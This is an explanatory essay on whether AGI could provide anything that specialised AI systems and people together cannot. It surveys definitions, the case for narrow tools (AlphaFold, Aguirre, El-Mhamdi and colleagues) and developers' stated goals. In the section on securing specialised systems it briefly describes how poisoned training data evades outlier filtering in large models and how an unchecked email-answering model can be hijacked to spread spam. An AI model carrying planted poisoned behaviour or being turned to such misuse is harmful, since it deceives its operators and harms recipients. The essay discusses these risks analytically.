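# What AGI Could Do That Specialised AI, People, or Both Together Cannot

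## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do. Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, aim to build it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) mention faster scientific discovery, higher productivity, universal assistants and personalised learning among the benefits they expect.

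A sceptic can agree that all of this is worth having and still ask why anyone needs AGI to get it. Specialised software already plays chess and predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person. For the work that software can't do, there are some eight billion people, who have general intelligence and can use the software. So what could AGI provide that specialised systems, people, or the two together could not already provide? Much of the disagreement about the answer comes from the wording, because "AGI", "could not" and "already" mean different things to different people.

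### The basic terms

*Narrow AI*, or a specialised system, is AI built for one task or a small family of tasks. For example, AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind trained to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, cannot translate a letter. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), people can recognise a narrow system because someone usually has to reprogram or reconfigure it to keep it working well after even a small change to its task. A narrow system can still outperform people. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

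An *expert system* is an older kind of narrow AI, a program that applies explicit rules collected from human specialists to problems in one field. MYCIN, a Stanford University program of the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify the bacteria causing serious infections and recommend antibiotics. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) recalls a once widespread belief among AI researchers that encoding human skills as formal rules and human knowledge as databases would be enough to produce general intelligence.

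Developers train a *general-purpose model* (or foundation model) once, on broad data, and users then adapt or prompt it to do many different tasks. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes software, drafts legal documents and fills in tax returns.

Two more terms describe who acts, and they apply to both narrow and general systems. *Tool AI* gives information or advice and leaves the action to a person, as when a navigation app suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it. An *AI agent* takes a sequence of actions towards a goal without approval at each step. The same model can be either. For example, Astra works as an agent when it orders a meal online for a user, and as a tool when it only lists restaurants. AGI could in principle be either too, although some definitions require autonomy.

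### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, sorts them by two criteria. The first is whether the AI can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. How likely the sceptic is to be right depends heavily on the definition.

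OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If this definition is right, the sceptic has a point almost automatically, because people are already paid to do most economically valuable work. Such a system would open up few new kinds of work, so its value would have to come from doing existing work better, faster or more cheaply.

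*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also looks at what AI can do, but across human cognition as a whole. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and tests AI systems with tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The definition is explicitly of human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a score of 100% would mean the abilities of one well-educated adult, which many people already have. Anyone who adopts this definition and argues that AGI could do something people can't therefore has to point to what becomes possible when software has those abilities, since its owner can copy it or run it all night.

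Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it had built in and how much experience it needed. He focuses on learning because engineers with unlimited training data can train a system to any level of skill at a fixed task, so that skill is weak evidence of how the system would cope with a different one. He concedes to the sceptic that skill at a task is a perfectly good measure of success if handling the task as originally specified is all that anyone wants. Narrow systems disappoint when a situation comes up that their makers did not plan for, or when somebody wants to use them for something else. The sceptic can still reply that people are good learners, so a person working with a specialised tool can do the learning. Whether that reply works depends on how often surprises come up and whether the person can deal with them in time.

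Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They deny that humans are general. By their account Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only for a human, because ordinary computers play far better. Their target includes work no person can do, so it is no longer enough to answer that the world's eight billion people could together do whatever such a system could. Specialised systems might be able to, and the group expects specialists to beat generalists.

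The two axes leave out how good the system has to be, and compared with whom. Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework makes the choice of humans explicit. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a "Competent" AGI performs like the median skilled adult on most tasks, and a "Virtuoso" AGI performs at the 99th percentile. A Competent AGI resembles a capable colleague, but nobody has ever been at the 99th percentile in most fields at once, so the sceptic would have to match a Virtuoso AGI with a large committee of specialists and hope that the committee works as well as a single mind.

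Most of these definitions also cover only cognitive work. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, so a system could pass their whole test without being able to do physical work such as unblocking a sink.

### Three readings of "could not"

People, software and general-purpose models all now search for jobs by going through vacancies, throwing out the ones that don't fit and working out which of the rest are worth an application. The Guardian's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra took 2 minutes 51 seconds to do a job search that would take a person five hours, which would make the model about a hundred times as fast. Does Astra provide something that people and specialised tools could not?

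On the *in-principle reading*, "could not" means that no number of people, with any specialised tools and any amount of time, could do the thing. That rules out job searches, which people managed long before they had computers, and nearly every other everyday task. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk both objected to LeCun's claim that humans are specialised, and Hassabis argued that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They were defending the word "general", but the argument also helps the sceptic. An AGI running on a computer can only do computable things, so if people could learn to do all of those, AGI could do nothing that people couldn't do in principle. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time, memory and attention, people handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. That seems right, but finite time and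 attention are practical limits, so they don't show that anything is beyond people in principle.

On the *practical reading*, "could not" means that people with tools could do the thing, but not at any realistic cost, speed or scale. A recruiter can spend five hours on one client. Giving each of a country's million job seekers a fresh search every morning would take five million hours a day, or 625,000 recruiters on eight-hour shifts, and nobody will hire that many. The sceptic's best reply is that those recruiters aren't needed, because vacancy sites already send automatic alerts to millions of people. The reply holds only if a list filtered by keyword is nearly as good as a search by something that has read the vacancies and the applicant's history.

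On the *net-benefit reading*, the sceptic grants that AGI would do the job better and asks whether the improvement is worth the risk and the expense. An agent that applies for jobs on a user's behalf needs the user's employment history and access to an email account, and it might send an application to the user's current employer. It also poses risks to other people that an email alert about vacancies does not, because a system general enough to look for jobs can do many other things. The Guardian reports that Astra has what OpenAI calls a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that the model could help cause a catastrophe by hacking into important systems, and OpenAI has had to train it to refuse advanced hacking tasks.

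People who answer one of these readings often believe that they have answered them all. Astra's time of 2 minutes 51 seconds is good evidence on the practical reading (if the results are as good as a person's), but not on the net-benefit reading, because a fast system can also be dangerous or expensive. A sceptic who shows that people could do every item on a list of proposed uses is right on the in-principle reading, but hasn't shown what it would cost to have them do it. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing Goertzel couldn't do alone, only faster. Goertzel also gets more done with it. His experience supports the sceptic on the in-principle reading and the other side on the practical reading.

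### What "already" refers to

When Chollet wrote in 2019, AI's successes were narrow, task-specific systems. In 2023, *Generative AI vs. AGI* still described all the AI in practical use until very recently as clearly narrow. While AI was narrow, "what we already have" meant people plus specialised programs, and any general system would have been new.

The baseline has changed since then. The frontier models of late 2026 (the most capable ones available) are general-purpose, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If a sceptic counts these models as existing tools, AGI looks less necessary, because they already do much of what people hoped AGI would do. But the sceptic is then relying on general systems to argue that nobody needs general systems. If the sceptic leaves the models out, the original argument stays consistent but compares AGI with an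 outdated set of tools. Anyone who claims that "AGI would add nothing" therefore needs to say what date the claim applies to and whether a model like Astra counts as an existing tool or as AGI.

That decision is hard because people disagree about whether AGI is already here. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Astra on September 3, 2026, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and described the term as a "mission concept". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026), which compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both companies also profit from excitement about AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,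 had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days before the launch.

Academics have made a more careful case. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, answered yes months before Astra existed. As Johnson summarises it for the University of California, Chen and colleagues take general intelligence to be breadth across many domains plus real depth within them. They see no reason to demand that a machine know everything or avoid every mistake, since no human does. They describe three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert performance such as gold medals at academic olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that frontier models had already reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

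Hassabis disagrees and expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), the missing pieces include memory, consistent reasoning and the ability to keep learning from experience after training. The last of these is the hardest for Chen and colleagues to dismiss as a demand for perfection, because every adult learns on the job. Continual learning was also GPT-5's weakest point in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, where the model scored zero for storing new long-term memories. That result is from 2025, but Hassabis still called continual learning an unsolved problem in April 2026.

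The evidence on learning within a single session has changed quickly. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones checked the claim that current systems are AGI against several families of definitions. The claim held under definitions that measure task performance, but not under those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, such as Chollet's. In September 2026 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which the system has to work out the goal and the rules by itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, measured 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of the levels Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but Live Science's *OpenAI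 claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that he declined to call it AGI. The puzzles are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of the work that people want done.

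## The case that specialised tools and people are enough

The *sufficiency argument* is the claim that specialised tools and people, alone or combined, make AGI unnecessary. Most of its holders put it in a sentence or two. Written out as strongly as possible, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. All useful work divides into tasks.
2. Engineers can build a specialised system for any task that matters.
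3. People can do whatever tasks are left over and join the parts into a whole.
4. A general system would add risk without letting anyone reach an end that people with specialised tools could not reach.

So nobody needs AGI, and everyone has a reason to do without it.

The premises about tasks, tools and people support the claim that AGI is unnecessary. The case against building it also needs the premise about risk, because something unnecessary can still be worth having. The argument is interesting only if "could not" means "could not in practice". On that reading, it requires that somebody can afford the specialised systems and that enough people are free to do the rest.

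### Who has held it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, gave an early version of this argument in the closing chapter of *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), where he asks whether humanity can avoid the problem of superintelligence. He believed that "domain expert AI" could supply most conceivable benefits without AGI. Under his test, a system is specific to a domain if nobody can switch it to a different one without redesigning it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can't learn to sort mail from any number of demonstrations, whereas an average person can become a cook, a driver or a babysitter after a little teaching.

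Yampolskiy claimed only that narrow AI could provide *most* of the benefits of AGI. He had proposed review boards, like those for medical research, to decide whether an AI project was limited to one domain or might lead to AGI. In an online discussion, though, he said that giving up or delaying AGI was desirable but that he didn't think anyone could do it. He was still urging a turn to narrow AI in an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026).

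Two commenters on an online forum had trouble saying where domain expert AI ends. The first thought that an expert system could design better computer chips by understanding only manufacturing, physics and chemistry. The second replied that a program able to use that understanding to improve a chip would no longer be just an expert system. The first then said that the program wouldn't really understand anything, but would combine materials at random, test the result and adjust its search. The second thought this would be extremely inefficient, because there are so many possible designs and prototypes are hard to make, and that the program now seemed too stupid to be an expert system.

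So the clearly specialised version probably would have failed, and the alternative that might have worked was no longer clearly specialised. A defender of the sufficiency argument can always claim that a specialised system exists for every task by calling every successful system specialised, but the claim is then true by definition and uninformative about AGI. Yampolskiy's test, which is to consider what happens when someone gives the system a different job, helps avoid this.

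*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for an essay prize from the philanthropic Future Fund, makes a bolder claim than Yampolskiy. It predicts that, given equal data, computing power and memory, 1,000 separate narrow networks would outperform a single AGI at any real business or military objective, because the AGI would take longer to train and check and would answer more slowly. It gives no experimental evidence for this. The essay also makes a safety argument, that a network whose settings stay frozen after training can't carry out a plan with several stages because it doesn't know which steps it has completed. This argument no longer holds, because today's agents run on frozen networks and can complete long tasks when the software around the network gives it a record of what it has done.

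Some people outside the field also make this argument. In the blog post *Do We Really Need AGI and ASI?*, Harris (2026) asks whether curing cancer requires knowing about Shakespeare, or driving safely requires knowing about Jane Austen. If not, he suggests, companies could save billions of dollars by building models for specific problems.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single giant model with a "society" of small language models, each superhuman in one field. If someone asked about a new drug, a coordinating model would send the legal part of the question to one specialist and the biochemistry to another, and the specialists would then reconcile their findings. Running only the relevant models would save energy, and an organisation could update one specialist without retraining the others. Belova and colleagues think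 such a society could come ever closer to the breadth of AGI, and that AGI in the form of one huge model would then be redundant.

### AlphaFold as the model case

AlphaFold is the best example for the argument that specialised tools and people are enough. Biologists have measured the shapes of only a small fraction of the proteins whose chemical sequences they know, and AlphaFold's predictions help to fill that gap. According to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), the free database it launched with Google DeepMind in 2021 contains predicted structures for over 200 million proteins. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports over 3.4 million users in 190 countries. The work behind AlphaFold won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

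AlphaFold fits all four premises. Predicting a protein's shape is a distinct task, and this specialised system does it better than any person. Biologists choose which proteins to look up and decide what to do with the answers. Its risks are small compared with those of a general system, since it can't write a phishing email or break into a bank. It also used little computation. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) estimates that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

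Goldfeder and colleagues treat AlphaFold as the prime example of specialisation. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry, because a system with limited resources that has to do both will probably do each worse than a specialist would. They compare this with evolution, where an organism with traits for many environments rarely has the best combination for any one of them. They also point out that engineers can aim a specialised system at tasks people do badly, such as drawing statistical conclusions from data with very many variables. That supports a division of labour in which people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses.

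AlphaFold shows that a specialised system suits some important tasks, but specialised tools and people are enough only if the same is true of *every* important task that people can't manage by themselves. AlphaFold answers a question that never changes, it learned from many structures that laboratories had already measured, and a new measurement can show whether a prediction is right. Many engineers lack these advantages. For example, nobody has a comparable set of correct answers to how a family should care for an ageing parent.

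Proteins often work by joining together, and researchers asked for predictions of these complexes to be added to the AlphaFold database. In March 2026 it gained 1.7 million of them. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* reports that the additions focus on 20 of the most studied species and on bacteria that the World Health Organization considers a priority. People who argue that specialised tools and people are enough expect progress to happen this way, with people noticing a gap and specialists extending the tool, though this extension came almost five years after the database opened.

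### Why specialise machines when specialisation is bad for people

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine give the most developed defence of specialisation in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (2025). They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks, and specialised if it offers only a few services, however complicated it is inside.

Assembly lines broke factory work into small repeated motions, which the sociologist Georges Friedmann called work in crumbs. Workers who do one narrow thing all day get bored and lose their sense of purpose, and many suffer physically. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that specialisation harms workers in these ways, but they hold that we have no moral duty to protect an algorithm, so giving a program one dull job forever does it no wrong.

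This reply seems right, but it doesn't answer other objections. Economists have found reasons why an organisation may do better to handle many steps itself. For example, a company that can't say exactly what it needs from a supplier may find it easier to make the thing in-house. Statisticians have shown that learning from several sets of data together can beat learning from each separately. Both points apply to machines, because neither depends on boredom.

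El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer these objections by pointing to the drawbacks of generality. Integration gives a few companies too much market power and spreads the damage when something goes wrong. When foreign hackers got into Microsoft's cloud in 2023, for example, they could have harmed all of the company's customers. Learning from pooled data takes more computation and gives attackers more chances to slip in malicious examples. These are good reasons to be careful with general systems, but they don't show that specialised ones do the work equally well.

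The second argument for specialised systems is that they are easier to secure, test and specify. On security, El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a model becomes more vulnerable as it gets more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The leading method for stopping a model from leaking private training data adds a little noise to every parameter, so a bigger model needs more noise. The leading defence against poisoned training data is to throw out examples that look unusual, but in a model with very many parameters even genuine examples lie far apart, so the malicious ones don't stand out. General models are harder still to secure because their developers train them on huge, mixed collections of web pages, where bad material is harder to find.

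El-Mhamdi and colleagues use SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, to show that specialised tools are easier to test. Experts have been able to study it thoroughly for decades because it does only one thing, and nearly all modern software systems now rely on it. A system with one job also needs few permissions. A translation program needs the text but not the internet or the webcam, so a hacker who takes it over can't do much with it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that limited permissions aren't a complete protection. If a company lets a language model answer email without anyone checking what it sends, an attacker can use it to spread spam.

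The points about parameters and mixed data, though, are reasons to use small models, while the points about testing and permissions are reasons to limit what a model is used for. A recommendation system with trillions of parameters counts as specialised under their definition because it offers one service, yet it should be as easy to poison as a chatbot of the same size. A company could also put a powerful general model behind a narrow interface with few permissions and gain much of the protection without building a specialised model.

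A specification states precisely what a system does well and what it can't do safely. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification before anyone uses it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think this is a major reason to prefer specialised systems, but they concede that email drafting, translation and content recommendation are extremely hard to specify. One difficulty is that a full formal description of many such tasks would run to more than a million lines of code, according to a conjecture they report. Another is that people disagree about what a good recommendation or a fair moderation decision is.

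They suggest specifying who decides in such cases, and how, as constitutions do for laws. They cite WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity running it all had a say in how software allocated donated food. That is a sensible way to settle disagreements, but it gives up the advantage they claimed for specialised systems, that someone could check the system against a precise description of its job. They also warn that a tool fitted too closely to one setting can fail when the setting changes. Biologists call a similar problem *hypertelia*, when an organ such as antlers grows so large that it gets in the animal's way.

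### Giving up AGI for safety

The safety version of the argument is easier to defend, because its holders can accept that AGI would bring benefits and argue only that they aren't worth the danger. *Just aware enough* (2026), which is mainly about evaluating awareness in artificial systems, argues that narrow systems are easier to explain, monitor and regulate because people know what they are for and how well they should perform. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, add that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon.

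Aguirre gives the fullest case. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he wants governments to prevent that combination through legal limits on computing power and strict liability for developers. He would allow many other systems, including general ones at about human level and narrow ones that far exceed people. Companies could also combine tools into larger systems that people can monitor, an idea he takes partly from Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services.

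Aguirre thinks that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" this way. He argues that the world already has experts, so it makes more sense to equip them than to replace them. Nuclear physics doesn't need an AI physicist, for example, because human physicists could do more with better tools. He concedes that cures for diseases will take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost", but says a cure is of little use if AI has set off a war in the meantime. He also thinks waiting is much better than rushing, because people may not get another chance if they rush and it goes wrong. If AGI does offer something that tools can't, they can build it later, once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still get the benefit.

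The "almost" matters because it leaves out everyone who dies waiting for a cure that might have come sooner. How much weight those deaths deserve depends on how likely the disaster is. In the forum discussion about chip design, one commenter said no possible benefit of AGI could justify the risk of destroying humanity. The other would have accepted a one-in-ten risk of wiping out humanity for a nine-in-ten chance of fixing the world's problems. The first then asked whether those problems really had a greater than 10% chance of destroying humanity in the near future. That is a fair challenge to someone who cares only about survival. People who also care about poverty and disease could accept some risk to end them, though few would accept 10%.

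Even if Aguirre is right about the risks, his case gives less support to the sufficiency argument than it seems to. He draws his line around a *combination* of properties, so the tools he wants to keep include fairly general ones. Narrow tools can also be dangerous, and he says an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it only answers questions. He also admits it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. His hope that people can manage powerful tools depends on the tools staying comparable to the best systems of March 2025, when he was writing. OpenAI's rating of Astra's hacking ability as "critical" shows how far the frontier has moved since then.

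### Choosing other research goals

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) makes a different case, against treating AGI as the field's goal. Two of the sixteen researchers who wrote it, El-Mhamdi and Tighanimine, also wrote the case for specialised machines. The paper describes six traps that make it hard to choose research goals well and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. For example, people who use the same word can wrongly believe they agree on a goal. Researchers also adopt goals because of money or luck. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

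The trap most relevant to specialisation is what they call *generality debt*, after technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts now. Developers who expect a tool to be good for everything can put off deciding what it is for, whom it should help and how anyone will know whether it works. They will have to answer these questions eventually, when doing so will take more work. An engineer can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but a system meant to work anywhere has no normal operating conditions to test.

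Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many at once instead of one large one, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They admit they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems, but they reject this reply mainly because people like AGI as a goal for its promise to unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

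This is good advice even for people who expect AGI to be very useful, so it isn't strong evidence that specialised tools and people are enough. A researcher could set out to cure one disease and find that a general system is the best way to do it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point out that for decades most of the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for misguided reasons, while industry invested heavily in expert systems. They use this history to argue for variety in research, and it is a reason to fund specialised systems now that general models get most of the attention. It should also make everyone cautious, because it shows how badly experts can misjudge which kind of AI the world will need.

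### How well the premises hold up

Whether doing all the tasks in a job amounts to doing the job is an empirical question, and the research that El-Mhamdi and colleagues review on it does not support their position. Sociologists who study workplaces have repeatedly found that workers, including managers, do more than the tasks in their job descriptions. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave part of the reason: "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before any reading changes, and nobody would have listed that as a task. So the premise that work divides into tasks is safe only if people stay close enough to the work to catch what the list leaves out.

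The easiest claim to test is that engineers can build a specialised system for any task that matters. Michaud and colleagues tested a simplified version of it by training small neural networks on strings of ones and zeros. The hard task was to work out whether 16 particular digits included an odd or an even number of ones. Each of four easy tasks was to do the same for only four of those digits. When the training data included the easy tasks along with the hard one, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard task within two billion examples. When the data contained only the hard task, none of the 40 did. This is probably because a network can learn the four small patterns first and then combine them, which is much easier than finding a pattern in 16 digits at once.

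If real skills are like this, some narrow systems will need broad training, and the premise fails for them. Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is contrived and that nobody knows how often the same thing happens with real ones. They say self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Aguirre accepts that a fairly small system can drive with reasonable reliability, but he thinks that driving safely enough takes extensive knowledge of the world. A car surely doesn't need Jane Austen, as Harris says, but it may need to know that a child could run into the road after a ball, and it is hard to list in advance everything of that kind that a driver might need to know.

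Michaud and colleagues also compared ways of making a narrow model, in this case a small language model that was good at predicting Python code. Cutting pieces out of an existing general model and retraining what was left needed less data than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a bigger model. Cutting out random pieces worked about as well as cutting out the ones that seemed least relevant to Python, so the skill did not appear to sit in any particular part of the model. The researchers had not tuned these experiments carefully, and they call the comparison tentative. If it holds, engineers can often make good specialised systems, but they need the least data when they start from a general one.

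Whether engineers can always build a strong narrow system by copying skills out of a general model depends on what the general model has learned. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, engineers should be able to copy out the ones they need. If it instead applies a single method to everything, a narrow system may never be as strong as a general one. The argument that specialised tools and people are enough depends on the first possibility, or something close to it, being true.

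Cost is a further problem. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite Adam Smith, who described how a pin factory made more pins by splitting the work into eighteen operations. Smith also saw that this pays only if the market is big enough to buy the pins. AlphaFold was worth building because it has millions of users, but many tasks matter a great deal to only a few people, or come up only once, and nobody will build a specialised system for each of them. People can do those tasks themselves, as the argument allows, but how many get done then depends on the cost of human labour.

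The same goes for joining the parts together. If people do it, the speed of the whole system depends on them, and how well they work with machines has to be measured. If a machine does it, it has to be fairly general. Belova and colleagues describe their coordinating model as lightweight and *general-purpose*. It only divides up questions and leaves the answers to the specialists. That is much less than AGI, but dividing up a question is often the hard part. For example, someone who doesn't know that a drug might interact with a common food won't think to ask a specialist about it.

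The premise that generality adds risk without adding new ends combines two claims. There is good evidence that it adds risk. Whether it adds new ends depends on whether timing counts, because a cure that arrives thirty years late will not help everyone an earlier one would have. If timing counts, Aguirre's concession about slower cures comes close to giving up the premise. He gives no figures for his judgement that we would lose "surprisingly little". That leaves him with the claim that the benefits aren't worth the risk, which he can defend without the rest of the sufficiency argument.

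The argument that specialised tools and people are enough relies on the world already having billions of general intelligences, so it can't also rely on the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, that people aren't general. They otherwise seem to give the argument its strongest support, since they reject AGI as a goal and hold that AI doesn't have to be general to be useful. Their evidence is that humans are very useful and, in their view, not general. Yampolskiy, however, uses humans as his example of general intelligence, because a person can switch jobs without a redesign. The two sides mean different things by "general", and the argument needs Yampolskiy's meaning.

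The system Goldfeder and colleagues want to build also counts against the argument. They would judge their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" by how quickly it learns new skills, including ones that people lack, and they expect it to start with broad knowledge of how the world works. By Yampolskiy's test, that is a general system. Their slogan about proteins and laundry rules out a single AI that does both jobs at once, but it allows one that could learn either. A sceptic can fairly cite them for the view that a specialist usually beats a generalist at the specialist's own task. But they want a machine that can become a specialist in whatever is needed next, so they don't think today's specialised tools and people are enough.

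## The uses proposed for AGI

Advocates of AGI usually answer sceptics by listing things it could do, such as curing cancer, tutoring every child or running factories. The heads of the companies building it have published such lists and revised them as the technology improved.

### What the developers say AGI is for

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to making AGI benefit all of humanity and to opposing uses that harm people or concentrate power unduly, but it names no beneficial use. Its definition of AGI comes closest, because it refers to economically valuable work and so suggests that AGI is for doing people's jobs.

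Sam Altman is more concrete on his blog. In "Three Observations" (Altman, 2025), published in February, he imagines a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and wouldn't have the biggest new ideas, but a company could run a thousand or a million of them, and other kinds of office work could have their own agents. He compares AGI to the transistor, which ended up in almost everything, though he thinks AGI's effect on science "may surpass everything else". In June he wrote about humanoid robots that mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories in order to build more robots. In September he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI work out how to cure cancer or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor, and that the world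 should build enough data centres to avoid having to choose between them.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) covers five areas: biology and health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He is most confident about biology and neuroscience, where he expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He is hopeful but not confident that it will bring fast growth to poor countries, and he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace, since it could help both sides in a conflict. He lists work and meaning as a problem that AI would cause, because people would need a purpose and an income after machines had taken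 over most jobs.

Demis Hassabis puts science first. When he pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010, he said step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to use it to solve everything else, meaning the big questions in science and medicine. In Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he hopes for cures for perhaps all diseases, and for fusion power, better batteries and new superconductors. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) lists his near-term priorities as human health, especially diseases that mostly affect poorer countries, followed by energy, climate and the environment.

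In the Stanford interview where he recalled the 2010 pitch (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis said that, given a free choice, he would have had researchers develop AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if that delayed it by about ten years. In a concession to the sceptic, he said the world wouldn't have had to wait for the benefits, because engineers could have used parts of the work to build more specialised systems like AlphaFold to cure diseases in the meantime.

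One of the leading builders of AGI thinks specialised systems could have provided many of the health benefits for a decade, though he doesn't claim they would be enough permanently. He told Manyika that today's techniques suit problems with a huge number of possible solutions, enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn which ones are plausible, and a clear measure of success. Predicting a protein's shape meets all three conditions. But finding out why some people with a faulty gene never fall ill has no obvious score to maximise, and neither does much of the work of curing a disease.

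### How the claims changed in 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, keeps OpenAI's mission but describes the goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Euronews (2026) reads the document as playing down AGI, which is now one part of a wider rollout of AI. Altman still expects new science and prosperity, and adds a use that the charter leaves out, defending against other AI. He wants models that are good at hacking to help secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and he wants society to prepare general defences against new pathogens, because some models may make them easier to create. This is a weak argument for building AGI, since without such models there would be less to defend against, but a better one for using them once somebody has built them.

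On November 30, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) gets, with safeguards before each step up. The next day Altman told a conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he expects them to help discover new science and to let people with a good idea build what once took a team years. The two statements are compatible, but by asking for limits, OpenAI's leaders accept that more intelligence isn't always worth the risk, as the sceptic argues on the net-benefit reading.

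Amodei's tone changed several times during the year. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes a January essay that was mostly about dangers. As one remedy, Amodei proposed that companies use AI to start new lines of business instead of only saving on labour. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that he had become more optimistic about office jobs. It suggested that either the evidence had changed his mind or his earlier warnings of a "bloodbath" had become too politically damaging.

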